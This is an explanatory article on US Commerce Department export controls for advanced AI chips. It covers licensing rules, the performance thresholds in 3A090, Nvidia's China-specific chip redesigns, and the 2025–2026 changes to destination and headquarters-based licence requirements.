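# US Commerce Department controls on AI chip exports: licences, notifications and gaps

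## What the export rules regulate and who runs them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Its first published rules on these chips came out in October 2022 and were aimed mainly at China. BIS has rewritten them several times since, most recently on 19 November 2026.

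The controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make the advanced chips that are critical for military advantage, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release on its October 2023 rules. The industry's main objection is that curbs on sales can push other countries to get their AI technology from China. Nvidia and AMD pressed this objection in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

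BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation law. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit movements that lack one. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which binds exporters at once while the agency collects comments. BIS used this procedure for its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on publication and left 60 days for comments.

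The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover commercial goods, including those with military uses. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons, and the Treasury administers embargoes, so a deal that the EAR allow may still need another agency's approval.

Other government bodies also help write BIS's rules. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

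"Super Intelligence" in that title is the government's new name for AI. Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the full text. Agencies need not change earlier regulations. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a November 2026 rule is therefore the same kind of product as an advanced AI chip in a 2023 rule.

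### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR control the movement of items, which can be commodities, software or technology. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines which movements they cover.

A company that ships an AI server from California to Malaysia makes an export. If the Malaysian buyer later sends it to China, that shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport. If the buyer keeps the server in Malaysia but hands it to a second company or puts it to a different use, that is a transfer (in-country), which the EAR define as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the server only passes through Malaysia on its way to China, the shipment from California counts as an export to China.

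Technology and source code can be exported without a shipment. If an engineer in Texas explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, or shows them equipment that reveals it, the engineer has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

When companies agree to the sale of chips or the use of a chip design, the export happens when the chips ship or someone hands over the design. Signing the contract is not an export, because a contract is not an item. Part 734 treats a transfer of ownership or control as an export only for spacecraft, so a change in who owns chips is not an export in itself. A sale of chips already in Malaysia can still need permission if it gives them a new end user there.

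Services also fall outside the definitions. A cloud company renting out computing power keeps the chips in its own building, and the customer receives only the use of them. BIS used to advise, as quoted by WilmerHale, that this service "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. The EAR do regulate some conduct directly, notably the activities of US persons anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military-intelligence users. Ordinary commercial cloud computing is not among these activities.

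Because of this gap, companies headquartered in China could apparently rent time on the most advanced AI chips in data centres elsewhere by the mid-2020s, though they could not lawfully buy them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS supported a bill to extend the 2018 Act to such access, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. The November 2026 rule instead relies on existing terms. It requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. These may be called restricted companies. Country Group D:5 is the EAR list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. If a data centre takes on restricted companies as customers after the chips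 have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the 2018 Act supports every part of this. BIS has an easier case for chips that have not yet shipped, because shipping them is plainly an export. Chips already installed abroad don't move when the customers change, so BIS has to rely on the words "change in end use".

### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

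BIS has authority over an item only if the item is "subject to the EAR". That phrase covers everything inside the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, with some exclusions such as published information. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia may fall into neither category. The foreign direct product rule closes most of this gap in coverage, and the de minimis rule adds foreign products with enough US content.

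Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item comes under the EAR because of the US technology used to make it. There are several versions for different products and countries. The one for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h), applies when a chip meets both of these conditions:

- It carries one of the listed Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), the codes that show which controls an item is under. The main ones are 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.
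- It is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant that is, in whole or in some "major component", the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A tool built outside the United States counts if it is the direct product of listed US technology. One essential machine can therefore bring a Taiwanese factory's AI chips under US rules, even if no other machine on the line is based on US technology.

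The October 2023 text of this version covered chips going to certain groups of countries, and chips going anywhere if they were for a restricted company, according to the briefing *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Since January 2025 it has covered chips going to any destination. In November 2026, BIS removed most of the rule that had introduced this worldwide scope but kept the scope itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the decision to keep it a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

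BIS has jurisdiction over every chip that is subject to the EAR, but whether a chip needs a licence depends on its classification, its destination, the customer and the use.

The de minimis rule concerns foreign-made products with controlled US parts inside. It is a test of value:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product

For most countries, including China, a product with a US share of 25 per cent or less is not subject to the EAR. For Country Groups E:1 and E:2, the lists of countries under the heaviest US restrictions, the ceiling is 10 per cent. If a Korean manufacturer sells a $100,000 machine containing $20,000 of controlled US-origin components, the US share is 20 per cent. Under this rule, the machine is subject to the EAR if it is sold to Iran but not if it is sold to China. The seller has to calculate the share. For some products,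 including certain chipmaking machines, there is no allowance.

This allowance will rarely exempt an AI server, because chips account for much of the server's price and the foreign direct product rule can apply however small the US share is. The November 2026 rule also withdraws the allowance for its new data centre control. Morrison Foerster describes the effect as "see-through", meaning that a covered US-origin chip remains controlled inside a foreign machine if the party shipping the machine knows of the prohibited use.

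### Permissions, filings and private notices

A licence is BIS's written permission for a transaction, given after an application. A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR. BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023) defines it as an authorisation to export or reexport, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a licence. An exporter that relies on an exception does not have to apply, but it bears the risk of having misread the conditions.

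Some exceptions require the exporter to send BIS a notification or reports. A notification must be filed before shipment as a condition of using the exception. BIS created an exception of this type for AI chips, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, in October 2023. Reports are filed after the event or at regular intervals. Under the November 2026 rule, for instance, suppliers may send covered chips to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the licence that the rule otherwise requires for those countries, provided they send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. A notification gives the government a chance to stop the chips before they leave the seller, while a report may arrive when they are already running.

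BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The letter specifies items that need a licence for certain destinations or customers, even where the general rules don't require one. Part 734 gives BIS a similar power over foreign-made items. Only two senior officials, or people acting at their direction, may use that power, and they must follow any oral notice with a written one within two working days. The November 2026 rule adds another such power for its data centre control. Someone who reads only the published regulations can therefore miss requirements that bind a particular seller.

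### How the rules developed

The October 2022 rule limited China's access to certain chips and to the equipment for making them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the US chipmakers' trade body, told BIS in comments that the rule's purpose was to limit the development and production of specific types of semiconductors in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule a year later. Among other changes, it required a licence for restricted companies wherever they were, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore.

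In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for the most advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists the main parts: tiers of countries, with 18 in the most favoured tier; caps on the number of chips for some of the others; and a new control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

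The text nevertheless stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months and caused confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement on restricted companies into its own worldwide licensing provision, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing the older requirement along with the new ones. BIS stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. The National Law Review warned in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) that companies might have broken the rules inadvertently in the meantime.

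The November 2026 rule made the rescission formal. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with narrower controls and deleted the control on model weights. BIS had already loosened its policy towards China in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case.

| Date | What happened |
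|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS released revised controls; the licence requirement for restricted companies outside China and other D:5 countries began on 17 November |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
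| 15 January 2026 | BIS opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China and Macau, in place of a presumption of denial |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirmed that restricted companies still need a licence wherever they are |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS introduced the data centre control, added licence requirements for five countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule |

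## Working out whether a chip is controlled

The first step in checking a deal is to classify the chip. For AI chips, the entry to check is 3A090. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the more powerful processors, 3A090.b covers less powerful ones, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. The processor paragraphs apply to graphics processing units (GPUs), tensor processing units, programmable logic and custom-built chips. Whether a processor is covered depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density.

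### Total processing performance

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Chips do both in one step, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies A by B and adds C. TPP combines the speed of this step with the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because data sheets conventionally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both examples come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures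 for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction notice that reprints the whole of 3A090.

Data sheets often give several speeds for one chip. The technical notes to 3A090 settle which to use:

- The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits counts as an 8-bit chip.
- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the one with the highest TPP counts.
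- The speed is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer advertises.
- Some chips go faster by skipping zeros in the data, a technique known as sparsity. The exporter uses the speed without it.
- If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

Excluding sparsity, as the rule requires, can halve a chip's TPP. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H100, but that figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

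Multiplying by the bit length keeps the measure from depending on which number format a manufacturer advertises. Chips typically run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a plain count of operations would make the H100 look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16, even though its TPP is the same at both.

### Performance density and the thresholds

The second figure relates a chip's power to its size:

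Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and one package can hold several. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that modern manufacturing processes use. Memory dies do not count, and neither do logic dies made with older, flat transistors. If all silicon counted, a manufacturer could add a cheap, older die to the package to increase the area and bring the chip's density under the limit. The H100 has a single logic die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

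A data centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

BIS introduced these thresholds in October 2023. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes a presumption, attached to 3A090.a, about chips leaving foundries, but no new thresholds.

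If a chip's TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800, its classification also depends on its applicable area, and a larger area can mean lighter controls. Suppose three data centre chips each have a TPP of 2,000. The chip with 300 square millimetres of applicable area has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. The chip with 500 has a density of 4.0 and falls under 3A090.b. The chip with 800 has a density of 2.5 and falls under neither paragraph.

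A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is outside the control only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic. The largest single die that standard chipmaking equipment can print is about 858 square millimetres, so a manufacturer could reach that area only by combining dies. The most powerful single-die chip outside the control has a TPP just under 2,400 and an area of more than 750 square millimetres, which keeps its density below 3.2.

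Nvidia's A100, the standard data centre AI chip when BIS wrote its first rule, has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0. Both are slightly above the cut-offs for 3A090.a, which suggests that BIS used the A100 as its reference point.

### Five chips and a gaming exemption

The National Law Review (2026) calculated approximate TPPs for the main data centre chips. The table lists them alongside TPPs for two Nvidia gaming cards, calculated from Nvidia's specifications. Speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity.

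| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 | 20,919 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with an exception available |
| Nvidia RTX 4080 (gaming) | 389.9 × 8 | 3,119 | 8.2 | Not controlled under 3A090 |

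The data centre chips score far above the threshold of 4,800. The B200, for example, scores more than seven times that, so classifying these chips doesn't require knowing their die area.

The RTX 4080 meets both numerical thresholds in 3A090.a.2 but is not controlled, because a note exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS (2023) said the note was meant to stop the wider thresholds from covering a growing number of non-data-centre chips. The exemption also applies to products containing such a chip, so putting an RTX 4080 in a gaming computer does not make the computer controlled.

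A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more loses the exemption and falls under 3A090.a like any other chip. But it qualifies for License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, which can replace a licence for China with a prior notification. Data centre chips in 3A090.a do not qualify, though those in 3A090.b do. After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia released a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

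This distinction is weak because it depends partly on how the manufacturer presents the product. Nvidia's L40S data centre card uses the same die design as its RTX 4090 gaming card. Designing a chip for data centres or marketing it for them is enough to lose the exemption, so a chip designed for gaming but advertised for data centres loses it. But the test applies to the product, so gaming cards keep their classification even if a buyer fills a data centre with them. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on how to make the distinction more precise.

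### Memory, servers and the .z codes

BIS added the memory paragraph in December 2024, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). 3A090.c has its own measure:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. The control applies when bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of about 7.3, well over the limit. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows the industry standard for high-bandwidth memory.

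Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory sold separately. It does not apply if the same package also contains a processor and processing is its dominant function. The exporter must then check the package's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A company can therefore need a licence to sell memory stacks to China, even though 3A090 does not cover the same stacks when they are mounted beside a slow enough processor.

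Few customers buy bare chips. The export classification for computers, 4A090, also covers electronic assemblies and components, and it applies to any of these that contain even one 3A090.a or 3A090.b processor. A commenter on the October 2022 rule objected that this was too broad for civilian products and asked BIS to exempt products that contained a single chip for a genuine reason. BIS refused because sellers could then avoid the control on a chip by building it into a larger product.

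4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. BIS said that it does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencers, for example, as computers, and that exporters should classify such machines without considering the AI chip inside. It gave a similar answer for routers and switches.

Many servers fall under another code because they encrypt data, and companies usually give encryption codes precedence when classifying products. In October 2022 BIS addressed this overlap with a catch-all phrase that applied the AI chip controls to items elsewhere on the list that met the same performance levels. Companies complained that their compliance systems could not handle a product that had one code but the licence requirements of another. A year later BIS replaced the phrase with ".z" paragraphs in nine existing codes. For example, an encryption product that would ordinarily be 5A002.a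 becomes 5A002.z if it also meets the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. The new labels also help officials pick out these shipments in export filings.

A server with eight H200s will usually carry the code 4A090, 5A002.z or 5A992.z, and the AI chip controls apply under all three. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US rules remains subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

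### How Nvidia redesigned its chips around the first test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule used a different test. To be controlled, a chip had to reach 4,800 on an earlier version of the performance measure and also exchange data with other chips over its links, or interconnect, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave processors idle. The link-speed condition also kept gaming cards, which compute quickly but have slow links, outside the controls.

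A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the controls by falling short of one. Nvidia cut the speed of the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 to make the H800. Neither change reduced the chip's TPP. Until BIS changed the test in late 2023, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800, which had more than three times the threshold performance.

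Good engineering could reduce the handicap of the H800's slower links. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that overlapped computation and communication to keep the processors busy.

BIS concluded in 2023 that chips outside the first test could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes how BIS dropped the link speed condition. A TPP of 4,800 became sufficient by itself, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. In one reply to commenters in the 2023 rule, BIS said it was keeping the link speed parameter, but the text of 3A090 contains no such condition.

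BIS added the density thresholds because it expected that buyers would next try to match a restricted chip by buying several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, for example, total 4,800. The thresholds now apply to each of these chips if it is small and efficient. Manufacturers can still sell chips with the same TPP and a much larger area, but the buyer then has to pay for more silicon to get the same computing power.

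### The H20

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay below the new thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 mm², so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, just below 3.2. These values are close to the maximum for a single-die data centre chip outside 3A090.

Nvidia was free to keep everything that the thresholds do not measure. Its specifications for the five chips show the effect of each version of the rule:

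| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not controlled | Controlled |
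| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster and its links are equally fast. The loss of computing power is severe for training but can matter much less for running a finished model, because of how language models generate text.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on one chip for one user, each token requires reading 70 gigabytes. At 4,000 gigabytes per second, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to do this. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same weights, so it is slower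 than the H20 on this task despite having almost seven times the TPP.

The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. On these simplified figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300. A busy commercial service would therefore get more out of an H100. The calculation leaves out the data a model stores about the text so far, which the chip must also read from memory and which grows with the length of the conversation. Including it would improve the H20's results relative to the H100's, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

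On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there, according to the company's securities filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments and later recorded $4.5 billion. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences for the H20.

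The government imposed this requirement by informing the companies directly and did not add memory bandwidth to 3A090. The H20 is therefore still below every threshold under the published formulas, even though Nvidia needs a licence to sell it to China. Memory bandwidth entered the published rules in January 2026, but it affects how BIS judges an export application, not whether a chip is controlled. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to export chips to China if the chips are within limits of 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a TPP of 21,000.

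### Many weaker chips, and the case for a simple number

Both processor paragraphs apply to each chip separately. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100's, but it is not a 4A090 computer because none of its chips reaches a threshold. An older entry for computers, 4A003, adds up performance across chips, and BIS told a commenter in 2023 that the two measures served different purposes. The November 2026 rule also uses a total, 12 million TPP, for data centres that serve restricted companies. Neither total affects how a chip is classified.

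The performance density limit makes using many weak chips more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes seven H20s, which contain seven times as much advanced silicon and draw 2,800 watts at their rated maximum, compared with 700 for the H100. The extra silicon and power are a heavy cost for a company training a large model, which also has to divide the work among more chips. A company running models gets some benefit from the extra chips, because seven H20s have more than eight times the H100's memory bandwidth.

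TPP may also become a looser limit as developers use shorter numbers. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can perform about 300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 4-bit numbers. If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers, the same threshold allows twice as much useful computation. Both speeds give the same TPP, which is sensible for comparing hardware but doesn't account for improvements in how people use it.

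BIS could respond by adding more criteria. The October 2022 test controlled only chips that met every criterion, so each extra one gave manufacturers another way to avoid the controls. Controlling chips that meet any one criterion would close gaps and catch more products. A memory bandwidth threshold added this way would have covered the H20 without private notices, and exporters would have known about it in advance. It would also have needed an exemption for any ordinary product with fast memory.

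Keeping the formula short has practical advantages. The first version relied on the word "operations", which the industry did not define consistently, and commenters told BIS they did not know how to do the calculation. Others warned that small companies would break complicated rules by mistake or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS considered publishing a manual but, after consulting its technical advisory committee, simplified the text instead. A seller can now work out the TPP from a data sheet without knowing anything about the customer, and an independent laboratory can check it.

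The industry also has a commercial reason to want the thresholds kept narrow. The US chipmakers' trade association said in its comments that overseas markets account for more than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales, and argued that companies need this income to pay for research (SIA 2024). That percentage covers all chips and all foreign countries, so it gives little idea of what a stricter limit on AI chips for China would cost.

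When a threshold is published, manufacturers know exactly how far they can go without triggering controls. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the threshold to enable AI work in China, she would control it the next day. But Commerce did not control the H20 until April 2025, when Nvidia had been selling it in China for about a year.

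## Checking whether the destination or the customer requires a licence

Some buyers can receive a chip that falls under 3A090 without a licence. To find out whether a sale needs one, the exporter checks where the chip is going, then where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and then the Entity List, on which BIS names individual companies whose suppliers need a licence. Any one of these can create a licence requirement, so an exporter who finds none for the destination still has to check the customer.

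### The destination

The longest-standing requirement covers Macau and the countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Countries that are also in Country Group A:5 or A:6, whose members get more favourable treatment, are exempt. In October 2023 the requirement covered China, Russia and Iran, as well as countries on much better terms with Washington, such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). By November 2026 it covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

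D:5 membership has the most serious consequences. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS presumes it will deny most applications for D:5 countries and approve those for D:1 and D:4 countries. The D:5 list also determines which companies are restricted outside their home country. When the United States lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia, BIS (2026) took the country off the list, effective 3 February 2026. A Cambodian company's branch in Japan can now buy AI chips without a licence, as long as the company has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

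On 19 November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies to shipments "to or within" these countries, so a Malaysian data centre operator that sells its servers to another Malaysian company may need a licence. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

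BIS placed the five-country requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR. In July 2026 that paragraph listed only 3A090.a chips and related products, while the next paragraph covered the weaker 3A090.b chips. A seller of 3A090.b chips should check the amended list of items before assuming the new requirement applies.

The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft therefore qualifies for the exclusion, but an independent Malaysian operator does not, even if both would run the same servers in the same place.

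### The United Arab Emirates

Chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) already needed a licence before November 2026, because the UAE was a D:4 country when BIS extended the chip controls to that group in 2023. Holland & Knight nevertheless list the requirement among that month's changes.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement. The rule that made this change, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the requirement for 3A090.b chips by adding the UAE by name to the paragraph that covers them. In the same rule, BIS commits to keep enforcing the requirement for 3A090.a chips in the UAE. The November 2026 rule preserves this arrangement.

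No licence is necessary if the ultimate consignee, meaning the party abroad that receives the goods, and all the end users are on a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees.
- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

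Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Approval removes only the licence requirement based on destination, so a sale would still need a licence if an approved recipient were obtaining the chips for a restricted company.

The UAE list is narrower than the exclusion for US companies in the five countries. A US cloud company that is not one of the eight needs a licence for a site in Abu Dhabi, but for a site in Malaysia its supplier only has to file monthly reports. BIS also expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 to keep their status without applying again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, reincorporating in the United States or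 selling a majority of the shares to Americans.

| Destination | Licence needed for a 3A090.a chip? | Recipients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and D:5 countries, such as China, Russia and Iran | Yes | None |
| D:1 and D:4 countries that are not in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Government agencies and approved companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the exporter reports monthly |
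| Elsewhere, such as Germany or Japan | No, but the customer may trigger a requirement | Not applicable |

### The headquarters test

Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence for AI chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company, whatever country they are going to. BIS introduced this test in November 2023.

BIS reads the word "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS argued in the preamble to the November 2026 rule that the test has always applied when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, even if another company receives them. On this reading, a sale needs a licence if a Chinese company pays for servers that a Malaysian operator will own and run. BIS applies the same reasoning to some rented computing power. It told companies that had broken the rule because they read it more narrowly to report themselves.

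For about a year, exporters had reason to doubt that the test still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips into the worldwide provision that BIS declined to enforce from May 2025, but had left the requirement for 3A090.b chips in section 744.23. Read literally, the rules required a licence to send a less powerful 3A090.b chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, but not to send the same subsidiary Nvidia's best chip.

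A decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule. BIS had announced its non-enforcement policy in a press release without submitting it to Congress or GAO.

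The Commerce Department argued that the press release only began the process of repeal and told the public how the department would use its discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which was not yet final. GAO rejected it for the non-enforcement policy because BIS had already told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone and had proposed no further step that might change this. The policy was therefore a rule in its own right, and BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

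3A090.a chips arguably still needed a licence worldwide if the non-enforcement policy had never taken effect, but Chinese subsidiaries in much of the world could buy them freely if it had taken effect in full. GAO did not decide whether the headquarters test still applied. The Holland & Knight lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule.

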